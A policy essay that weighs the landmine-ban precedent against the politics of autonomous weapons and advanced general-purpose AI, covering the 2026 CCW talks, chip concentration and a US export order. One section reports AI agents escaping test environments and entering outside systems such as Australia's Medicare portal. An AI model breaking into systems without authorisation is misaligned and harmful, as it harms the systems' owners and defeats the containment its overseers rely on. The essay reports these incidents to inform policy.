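In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning systems designed or used to target people directly. Under the proposal, armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A farmhouse with soldiers inside can also be a lawful target, but only because of what the soldiers are doing there, which an autonomous weapon would have to determine without human help. Neither limit was in the draft, so the ICRC was asking governments to include both in a future treaty.

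The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the closest parallel to the landmine ban. The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, said in OPB's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that the technology doesn't understand the signals a person would use to recognize them. Like a mine, such a weapon might attack anyone who triggered it. The analogy could weaken as software gets better at recognizing these soldiers, which a mine's pressure plate can't do.

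For weapons that would remain legal, the ICRC has since 2021 proposed limiting the area they cover and how long they operate, and requiring that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off. These are rules about use, like those in the CCW's mine protocol. The ICRC's study of mines found that soldiers under fire seldom followed such rules. Software might make compliance more reliable, since programmers can stop a drone from attacking outside a set area and make it record what it did, though normally only the army that owns the drone would see that record.

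### Defining a function

Negotiators defined a mine by what sets it off and a cluster munition by what it releases. Both are physical features fixed at the factory. Autonomy is a function, and software often turns it on or off. An update can let a drone that was under a pilot's control in the morning look for its own targets that afternoon, without visibly changing it. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, but would learn very little about a drone's autonomy by looking at it.

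The experts' draft tried to deal with this by describing what the weapon can do. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and "technological components" that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The word "combination" matters because the software that chooses the target may run on a computer miles from the drone.

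Small differences in wording change what a definition covers:

- **A drone that finishes an attack by itself.** A pilot picks out a truck, jamming cuts the radio link, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred meters. A person selected the target, so the drone is probably outside the draft's definition when used this way. If the same software can also pick a new truck, the drone is probably inside it.
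- **A ship's defensive gun.** Navies have for decades used guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. They fit the definition, and almost nobody wants to ban them. This is a large part of the reason for having a second, regulated category.
- **A landmine.** ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Read literally, that covers a mine, although a mine does not identify anything.

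In a 2018 position paper, China gave the experts a far narrower definition with five features: the weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expected. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so a ban on that class would require the major powers to give up as little as the blinding laser protocol did.

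Reports from the war in Ukraine show that whether autonomous weapons are already in use depends heavily on the definition. According to OPB, people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used there and in Gaza. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armies have deployed drones able to strike independently, but only in a few cases. The ICRC calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". These accounts may partly be describing the same drones in different words.

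Autonomous weapons also leave poor physical evidence of how they were used. After the war in Lebanon, researchers could calculate the M85's failure rate by counting shell casings and unexploded bomblets. The wreck of a drone shows that it hit a bus, but usually not whether a person or a program chose the target. Campaigners will therefore find it hard to produce a casualty figure for autonomous weapons as convincing as the ones for mines.

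### Proposals for a negotiating mandate

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In September, six governments co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called on CCW members to begin negotiating in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, also co-sponsored the forum.

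In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a negotiating mandate. It called for 25 days of negotiation in three sessions during 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but it contains the most detailed public account of the talks. The proposal left open which weapons to prohibit, much as the Oslo Declaration had in 2007. Five of the seven governments had belonged to the core group for the landmine treaty, the cluster munition treaty, or both.

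Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the conference, offered a slower version of the seven-state proposal on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of talks a year in 2027 and 2028 and kept the proposal's main point, a draft protocol that would bind the states that joined it.

Six days later, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

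Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots published another count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The totals measure different things.

| States | What they supported |
| --- | --- |
| 163 | A UN resolution asking CCW members to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding |
| 130 | A binding instrument in general, at some point since Automated Decision Research began keeping track |
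| 98 | A binding instrument, at the November conference |
| 76 | Negotiating on the experts' draft, before the changes of September |
| 7 | A formal proposal for a draft protocol within a year |

Support is also lower among the governments that participate most actively. Automated Decision Research identified the 26 countries that spoke most often at the experts' session in March 2026. Thirteen backed a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

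Even so, treaty supporters were in a much stronger position than their predecessors. Only about 40 states favored a landmine ban in Geneva in 1996, and 25 signed Sweden's call on cluster munitions in 2006. If the 98 states were all CCW members, they had enough votes to pass a binding mandate under the two-thirds rule used in Dublin, which would have required at most 86.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

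The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' speaking rights. Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day, and to be able to end the slot if it thought their remarks were political. Its main target was the European Union, which had used its time as an observer to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The same dispute had prevented two smaller CCW meetings from adopting their agendas the week before, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026).

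CCW members had already struggled to hold ordinary meetings. Their annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes because delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the review conference, and organizers had to cancel some formal sessions. Delegates worked on the mandate behind closed doors, starting with a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 that a clear majority supported. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed.

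| Time | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" to codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
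| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Treaty supporters gradually made concessions to get an agreement, and the conference ended after four in the morning.

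The new verb may be the least important change, though it got most of the attention. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, on a proposal from Russia, and that committee wrote a treaty. But its mandate named a convention, while CCW members have promised only an instrument. They have also dropped any mention of prohibitions and written the veto into their mandate.

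The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement. In The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it was disappointing but "could have been much worse". The experts have two more years and a deadline, and the mandate doesn't rule out a protocol.

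Treaty supporters could also have used the veto themselves. Stop Killer Robots had advised governments beforehand to reject any mandate without a specified outcome, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources", but no government did. By accepting the weak mandate, supporters kept the CCW's work on the subject going and made it harder to justify leaving. A complete collapse would have ended that work and removed the main reason for waiting.

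### Where the major powers stand

Russia opposed negotiations outright. It voted against the October resolution, blocked the agenda, and on the last night objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

The United States also voted against the resolution and opposes binding rules. Before the conference, it proposed taking five years to draft voluntary guidelines. But it did not always side with Russia, and it criticized Russia's conditions on observers. Løvold blames both countries for the result, while The Express Tribune attributes the final weakening to Russia. Russia was still objecting at 2:00 on Saturday, so it remains unclear whether the United States would have accepted that version if Russia had.

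Israel voted against the resolution too, and The Express Tribune lists it with Russia and the United States as an opponent of binding rules.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, by contrast, said in October 2025 that it supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that the CCW is the most appropriate forum. China was not among the five states that voted against the resolution a year later. At the 2021 review conference, its ambassador had urged great powers to "exercise restraint" in developing AI weapons, the SCMP reported.

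That position commits China to very little, because China can decide when conditions are mature and has defined the weapons so narrowly. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that a Chinese official told a military AI summit that weapons must always remain under human control, but that China did not endorse the summit's declaration. Løvold's account of the last night in Geneva doesn't mention China. It may have been willing to accept a stronger text, or content to let Russia object. Either way, its preference for the CCW suggests that it would stay away from talks held elsewhere.

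### Copying the landmine campaign

In 2021 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer published *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, which compares the campaign with earlier efforts to ban blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They argued that the campaign was unlikely to succeed because campaigners had modeled their strategy on past bans without adapting it to autonomous weapons.

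They objected mainly that autonomous weapons are not a class of objects that states can list and destroy. They recommended that campaigners concentrate on human control over the use of force, which a treaty could require whatever the weapon looks like. In an article two years earlier, they had also urged campaigners to put human dignity first. The objection to letting any machine decide to kill a person still holds if machines become more accurate, unlike the objection that they make mistakes.

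The campaign did change course, though not only because of Rosert and Sauer. It began under the slogan of a ban on killer robots. By late 2019 it was proposing a treaty that combined specific prohibitions with a general duty to keep human control, and in October 2026 its director, Nicole van Rooijen, called on states "to prohibit and regulate these weapons". The campaign has kept other parts of the landmine model, such as short deadlines and public counts of supportive states.

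The November result supports Rosert and Sauer's argument less than it might seem to. The campaign's message had persuaded about 100 governments, enough to win a vote, but a single objection was enough to defeat it. Their point about definitions still applies. A treaty on human control would be harder to verify than one that requires members to destroy a stockpile, and members could disagree for years about what it required.

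### Staying in the CCW until 2028

The best reason to stay in the CCW is that Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel are all members. A protocol they accepted would cover most of the countries building these weapons, which neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty did. The experts already have a text and a timetable. Staying also suits cautious governments, which would rather exhaust the options there first, as Ireland did before it hosted the cluster munition talks.

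The blinding laser protocol of 1995 is the precedent for success, but few armies wanted blinding lasers, while several are spending heavily on autonomous weapons. By 2028 the experts might agree on a ban as narrow as China's 2018 definition, or on voluntary guidelines. A strong protocol would require Russia and the United States to change their positions, which the mandate gives them no reason to do.

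The delay could also make a treaty harder to reach. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, quoted by ABC News. Once soldiers have trained with a weapon and companies have sold it, more governments will have something to give up. The Oslo Process faced the same problem with the M85, but one type of bomblet is a smaller obstacle than software that most of the world's armies depend on.

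Because CCW members meet every year, governments that stay could decide now to leave after the 2027 meeting if the draft still contains no prohibitions. This would delay them by one year instead of two, and the prospect of talks elsewhere might get them more from the CCW, as it did with cluster munitions in 2007.

The CCW decides by consensus as a matter of practice, and Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Members could also try to return to the older understanding and call a vote. But Russia held up a whole conference over the speaking order and would presumably fight a change in the voting rules at least as hard.

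### Moving to the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by vote and includes more than 60 countries that don't belong to the CCW. In 2016 it opened the nuclear ban negotiations with the support of 123 states, compared with the 163 that voted for the October resolution on autonomous weapons. Talks there would also have the UN standing that some governments require before taking part.

A move to New York may not get all 163 votes that the resolution got, because the resolution asked CCW members to negotiate, and a government could support that while opposing the move. China, for example, has said it prefers the CCW. The 98 states that wanted a binding instrument in November are a better starting estimate of support, and 98 votes would probably be enough if others abstained.

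Opponents of an autonomous weapons treaty could also join the negotiations. In the Arms Trade Treaty talks, the United States obtained a consensus rule, which then let three other states block the text. To avoid this, supporters would have to settle on a voting rule at the start and be willing to lose participants over it. They may also have to wait until autumn 2027, when the relevant committee next meets.

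### Convening separate talks

Organizers of separate talks could set a deadline, allow a text to be adopted by vote, and require participants to accept the goal first. Two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modeled on the 1997 and 2008 treaties. The Express Tribune reports that some observers and former military officials also want states to be ready to leave the UN framework.

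The seven states behind the October proposal would make a natural core group. They come from Europe, Latin America and the Pacific, most have done this before, and they could start from the experts' draft as it stood before September. They would also have many more interested governments to work with than Norway had when it invited states to Oslo.

As of 5 December 2026, no government appears to have publicly offered to host such talks. That may not mean much after two weeks, since Norway spent most of 2006 looking for partners in private. But Norway had its announcement ready before CCW delegates went home, and no government did this time. A host would also need money for research and for poorer delegations' travel. Norway supplied much of that money for the Oslo Process.

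The larger doubt is whether a treaty would have much effect. Organizers can avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, and they can probably make the ban narrow enough by limiting it to systems that target people. But they can't reduce the weapons' military value to states that don't join. Russia, Israel and the United States would almost certainly stay out, so the treaty would probably bind its members and change little elsewhere, at least at first.

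Those members could still matter because some, including Brazil and Italy, have arms industries, and a ban would apply to what their companies make and export. It would also give buyers and investors a standard to cite, as the cluster munition treaty did with Textron. Autonomous weapons are harder to boycott than cluster munitions, however, because much of their software and many of their parts also have civilian uses.

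### Ukraine and the European states

The war in Ukraine gives each side of this argument its strongest evidence. Løvold links the campaign's urgency to reports that autonomous weapons have killed civilians there, and Ukrainians told OPB of drones "hunting" people on their way to shops and schools. But jamming has given both armies a military reason to use more autonomy, because a drone that loses its radio link to the pilot is lost unless it can finish the attack on its own.

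A treaty that banned all such drones would require Ukraine to give up weapons that Russia would keep. Ukraine has already declared the landmine ban suspended for that reason, and it would have little reason to join a similar treaty. Under the ICRC's version, Ukraine could keep autonomous drones that attack tanks, artillery and other drones, but would give up those that target soldiers. That would still be a significant sacrifice in a war where both sides use drones against individual infantrymen every day.

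European governments would face the problem as suppliers. If an autonomous weapons treaty copied the earlier treaties' ban on assistance, a German company that sent Ukraine targeting software might be breaking German law. NATO members would also want something like the cluster munition treaty's interoperability clause to cover joint operations in which an American system chose the targets.

These governments are already divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland helped write the October proposal, and OPB lists France, Germany and Italy among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France and Germany are fairly recent supporters of binding rules; in 2017 they proposed a political declaration instead. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty did so because of the threat from Russia, and autonomous drones may appeal to them for the same reason.

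In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, and support was similarly strong in France and Germany. But people in those countries might answer differently if the question mentioned that Russia would not sign, so public opinion probably won't settle the issue.

An organizer who wants European states near Russia to join would therefore do better to start with the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and to regulate rather than ban autonomous defenses against missiles, drones and vehicles. Even then, some of these states will probably attend only as observers.

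## How far advanced general-purpose AI resembles landmines

A treaty on autonomous weapons would at least deal with weapons. Advanced general-purpose AI, meaning the most capable models that people can use for many different tasks, is mostly a commercial product, and a few companies build it. Some writers still look to the landmine ban for guidance on AI. Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, grants that mines and AI are very different technically but calls the politics "remarkably similar". That paper is mainly about AI weapons, but the same argument can be made about AI in general. It has three premises and a conclusion:

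1. A coalition of willing governments can adopt a binding rule without the major powers.
2. The rule attaches stigma to whatever it forbids.
3. Stigma changes what governments and companies outside the treaty do.
4. Middle powers can therefore shape AI that other countries build.

### Testing the argument

The first premise is mostly right. Governments that hold their own talks can keep opponents from vetoing the result, and they have done so several times. But they still need enough willing participants, and on military AI the number has been falling. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 states at a 2026 summit on military AI signed its voluntary declaration, compared with more than 60 at each of the two earlier summits. Ariga thinks that governments fear handicapping themselves against rivals, and that some don't know what their relations with the United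 States or China will be in a few years.

The second premise depends on what the rule forbids. People can recognize when someone lays a mine, and a mine has one purpose. An AI model can help a hospital find a flaw in its software and also help a criminal exploit that flaw. A treaty could stigmatize the criminal use, but it would have trouble stigmatizing a product that many voters rely on at work.

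The third premise was only partly true even of landmines, since the stigma against them gave way when the military need became urgent. The US government already treats military AI as urgent. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy, which Ariga quotes, says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means making AI do what people intend). It also calls for the military to start using leading models within 30 days of their public release. A technology that a government wants this badly is closer to nuclear weapons than to mines, and the nuclear ban has not led any nuclear-armed state to cut its arsenal.

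Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would follow only if middle powers had some leverage over the countries and companies that build AI. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, which praises Canada's AI strategy, concedes in passing that middle powers "have little control" over the gravest risk, an AI that is more intelligent than people and that nobody can contain. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, makes a similar point about arms control in general.

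### Who holds the technology

The research organization Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share is growing, and was 78% for the first half of 2026 according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

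Ownership of AI computing capacity is at least as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

Stanford University's annual AI Index is the usual source for counts of notable AI models by country. Citing the index, The Next Web (2026) reports that American organizations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organizations produced 30. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, a summary by Data Party THU, puts the Chinese figure at 31 and also lists five models from South Korea and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

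| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing capacity acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Computing capacity at the end of 2025, by owner | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At most about 24% |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 or 31 | 8 |

The first two rows differ because a Microsoft data center in Ireland counts as Irish by location and American by ownership. Older figures also still circulate. In June 2026 Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, put the American share of AI infrastructure at 75%, China's at 15% and Europe's at less than 5%, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). His American and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's estimates from May 2025, so they probably overstate China's current share.

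The eight models from other countries also make the field look more open than it is, because a notable model need not be among the most capable. Using Epoch's data up to August 2026, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train the most advanced, or frontier, models.

Chinese AI models are closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip figures. The Next Web reports that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by less than three percentage points, although private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States. A rule that only American companies followed would therefore leave close Chinese competitors unrestricted.

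Other countries do control parts of the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), and Ariga points to the Netherlands' dominance in advanced chipmaking equipment. But Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, argue that neither a link to a country's companies nor a location on its territory by itself gives its government control. They divide the supply chain into 137 elements and find that Swiss companies are linked to nine of them, only one of which is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with four elements on its territory and one linked to a Vietnamese company.

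### The features side by side

| Feature | Mines and cluster munitions | Advanced general-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a rule would forbid | A type of weapon that an inspector can recognize | A model, a way of building it or a use of it |
| Who suffers | Mostly civilians near where the weapon fell | Potentially anyone, in any country |
| Whether the harm has happened | Yes, for decades | Some has, but the worst that people fear has not |
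| Military value | Modest for mines, higher for cluster munitions | High and rising |
| Economic value | Small | Very large |
| Who owns it | Armies | A few companies, most of them American |
| How many states have it | Dozens | Two, for the leading models |
| Whether outsiders can see a breach | Often, from debris and injuries | Seldom, because companies hold most of the evidence |

Kamnerdrat thinks the campaign against autonomous weapons has suffered because it warns of harm that has yet to happen. Surgeons could show what mines had already done, whereas opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons could dismiss the danger as futuristic. Advocates of a treaty on advanced AI have the same problem, since the most serious harms they warn of are also in the future. Just Security argues that the stakes justify acting before the harm occurs. Governments banned blinding lasers in this way, but hardly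 any army wanted them.

Advanced AI has far more economic value than landmines. Mines sold for a few dollars each, while DW reported in June 2026 that investors had valued Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, at almost a trillion dollars. Giving up advanced AI would take it away from a country's businesses and hospitals as well as its army, whereas giving up mines meant losing a cheap weapon.

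Breaches would also be hard to detect. Unlike laying mines, training a forbidden model leaves nothing in the ground for researchers to count. Chips are easier to trace, but estimates of how many are smuggled are still very uncertain. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing capacity in China.

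### What a member gives up

When a government joined the Mine Ban Treaty and destroyed its stockpile, those mines could never injure anyone, whether or not Russia joined. Many members had mines to give up, and members of the cluster munition convention also destroyed large stockpiles. The treaties would have done some good even if they had never influenced countries that stayed out.

Most middle powers have no leading AI models to give up. If Norway, New Zealand and a hundred other countries promised never to build one, they would remove very little risk, because American and Chinese developers could continue as before. About 82% of the world's recently acquired computing capacity is in the United States and China. A treaty of this kind would have to work almost entirely by influencing non-members, which was the weakest part of the landmine and cluster munition treaties' record.

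The difference is larger because AI can cause harm from far away. A mine in Myanmar cannot injure anyone in Norway, so Norway could protect its people by keeping mines off its land. A model running in a California data center can break into a computer in Australia, and Australia cannot prevent that by deciding not to build such a model.

A promise not to build could matter more later, but only if the United States and China restricted their own developers. Some companies might then look for another country to work in, and a treaty signed in advance could keep them out of the countries that had joined. Countries with large data centers would then be giving up business by keeping their promise.

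Middle powers use a great deal of AI. They can refuse to buy a product or bar companies from selling it, which gives them more influence than promising not to build something they would not have built anyway.

### Three reasons the precedent might still help

**AI has few actors to influence.** The landmine campaign had to win over more than a hundred governments, while the leading AI models come from a handful of companies. In principle, a small group of suppliers could put pressure on these companies. Ariga suggests that the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could make access to their part of the supply chain depend on testing and incident reporting. Liu (2026) also argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers gain more from combining complementary strengths than from each trying to become independent.

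Withholding chipmaking equipment, however, would be bargaining over supplies, which played no part in the landmine treaty. A country can do it without a hundred treaty signatures or a stigma against the technology, provided it controls the equipment and is willing to face retaliation. American technology companies are also well placed to resist regulation. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries.

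**Companies care about their reputation.** Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on people around the world adopting their best models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Textron stopped making cluster munitions even though it sold them to only a few governments, so companies with customers in every country might worry more about their reputation.

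Anthropic has already accepted some losses over how governments use its models. Early in 2026 it refused to lift its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon called the company a "supply chain risk" and threatened to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But Ariga reports that the US military went on using Claude in targeting operations in Iran after the official ban, so a company's principles may not be enough to restrain a government.

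European law can influence companies without relying on shame. Just Security describes the "Brussels Effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, in which firms follow European rules everywhere because running several versions of a product is inconvenient. This works only while the European Union keeps its rules, and the EU has begun to soften and delay parts of its AI Act under pressure over competitiveness.

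**Some uses of AI are as narrow as those of a mine.** The Australian Institute of International Affairs recommends starting with restraints that each military has its own reasons to want. An army whose systems can escalate a fight without permission endangers itself first, so its commanders would want to forbid this whatever the enemy does. A hostile neighbor would therefore give members no reason to leave, whereas Russia gave members of the Mine Ban Treaty a reason to leave. But such rules would restrict only what governments already have reason to avoid, and they don't cover the companies building more capable models.

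### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models the company had released days earlier. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not cut off only foreigners, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

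Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. It considered the problem minor and called it a poor reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

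America's allies had no more access than anyone else. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. At that week's G7 summit, leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). By the end of the month, the department had authorized release to some named partners. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

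The order showed that a government can stop an advanced model within a day, whereas Canada's coalition needed 14 months just to get a landmine treaty signed. One letter was enough to remove two of the world's leading models because Anthropic ran them on computers it could control. It would not have worked for a model that people had already downloaded.

But the government that did this was the one with legal power over the company. It didn't need a treaty, a coalition or stigma, and other governments had no say in when the ban began or ended. The episode supports the idea that concentration makes AI easier to control, but it also shows that the United States has most of that control.

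It is harder to tell whether foreign customers had any influence. French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, and more than 170 technology executives signed a letter against the ban. The controls ended within three weeks. Lutnick credited the government's work with Anthropic, and the American industry had its own strong reasons to want the ban lifted, so the allies' complaints may have made little difference.

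They also wanted more AI, whereas the governments that Canada and Norway gathered to ban landmines and cluster munitions wanted fewer of those weapons in the world. In June 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the lesson was to "build out and diversify". Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wanted France to master AI as it had mastered nuclear power. Few governments that feel this dependent will want to promise to do without advanced models. If they build their own, a later promise of restraint would matter more, but there would also be more developers to restrain.

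### AI agents that broke into outside systems

Since July 2026, AI companies have disclosed several cases in which their agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI reported on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and that one had hacked into a system belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Claude models gaining access to three organizations' real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

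The case that drew the most political attention was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and that three other government systems may have been compromised. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he used the case to argue for global safeguards on AI.

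These incidents play part of the role that mine victims played in the landmine campaign. They are evidence against the complaint that the danger is imaginary, since agents have now entered real systems that nobody had asked them to enter. They also gave the head of a middle power's government a concrete story to tell other governments.

Advanced general-purpose AI has not caused the human harm that landmines did, though. Mines killed or injured thousands of people every year, and cluster munition survivors lobbied delegates in person. The Medicare breach has no known victims who could do the same. Officials did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and no Australian is known to have lost anything by it.

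AI companies also control much of the evidence of harm, whereas surgeons and deminers could count mine injuries without asking the manufacturers. Australians learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told their government, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, reports that this took months. Anthropic at first missed its fourth case when it searched 141,000 test transcripts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It then searched 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done without its help, and found no others. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. This is an improvement, but it depends on the company's consent.

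The incidents also suggest a different remedy, which is to make test environments more secure. Anthropic attributed its cases partly to a test setup mistake that left models connected to the internet even though they had been told they were in a simulation. Governments that kept mines also blamed careless users, and they eventually lost that argument. It is still quite persuasive for AI tests, because better security would have prevented several of these break-ins.

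Just Security draws a comparison with dangerous germs, which scientists study in laboratories that meet agreed safety standards. Most states have adopted the World Health Organization's standards without a treaty. Under that model, the break-ins would lead to rules on where companies test their agents and how soon they report an escape. Australia's first response was also regulatory. It plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

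A break-in that shut down a hospital and killed patients would affect the public more. It could lead to a treaty, but it could equally lead Washington to tighten its control of American models, as it did in June over a much smaller worry.

### Which AI problems fit the precedent

Some of the problems AI raises resemble landmines much more than others do. The most useful questions for comparing them are whether a rule could name something specific, whether people can see the victims, and whether a member would reduce harm by keeping its own promise.

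| Problem | Specific enough to forbid? | Visible victims? | Does a member's own restraint help? | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Yes | Some | Yes, if it makes or buys them | Fairly good |
| Sexual deepfakes of real people made without consent | Yes | Yes | Yes, at home | Good, but national law may be enough |
| AI surveillance of whole populations | Partly | Yes | Yes, at home | Partial |
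| AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | None | Only if it has nuclear weapons | Closer to blinding lasers |
| Agents that escape from tests | Yes, as a duty to contain and report | Few | A little, since most leading developers are elsewhere | Partial |
| Training ever more capable models | No agreed limit | None yet | Very little | Poor |
| Dependence on a few foreign companies | No | No | No | None |

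AI surveillance resembles landmines in that a government can protect its own people by acting alone. A government that stops using AI to track its population protects those people at once, whatever China or the United States does, just as a government that cleared its own minefields did. But governments find surveillance useful, and the ones that use it most would be the last to join a treaty.

Almost no middle power has nuclear weapons, so a promise by the others to keep AI out of launch decisions would change nothing by itself. But the nuclear powers have their own reasons not to let software start a war. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. A forum that includes the nuclear powers, even one where they can veto decisions, may suit this problem better than talks without them.

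Dependence on foreign companies calls for tools other than bans. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives recommends competition law, conditions on public contracts and publicly owned AI.

The landmine model is least suited to governing the training of more capable AI systems, where people also fear the worst outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, with verification at the center. The landmine and cluster munition treaties, led by Canada and Norway, went ahead without either country. At the end of July 2026, leading scientists at American AI companies and some 1,300 others appealed to the US government for an international effort to develop ways of pacing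 the most advanced AI work.

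## Designing a middle-power agreement on AI

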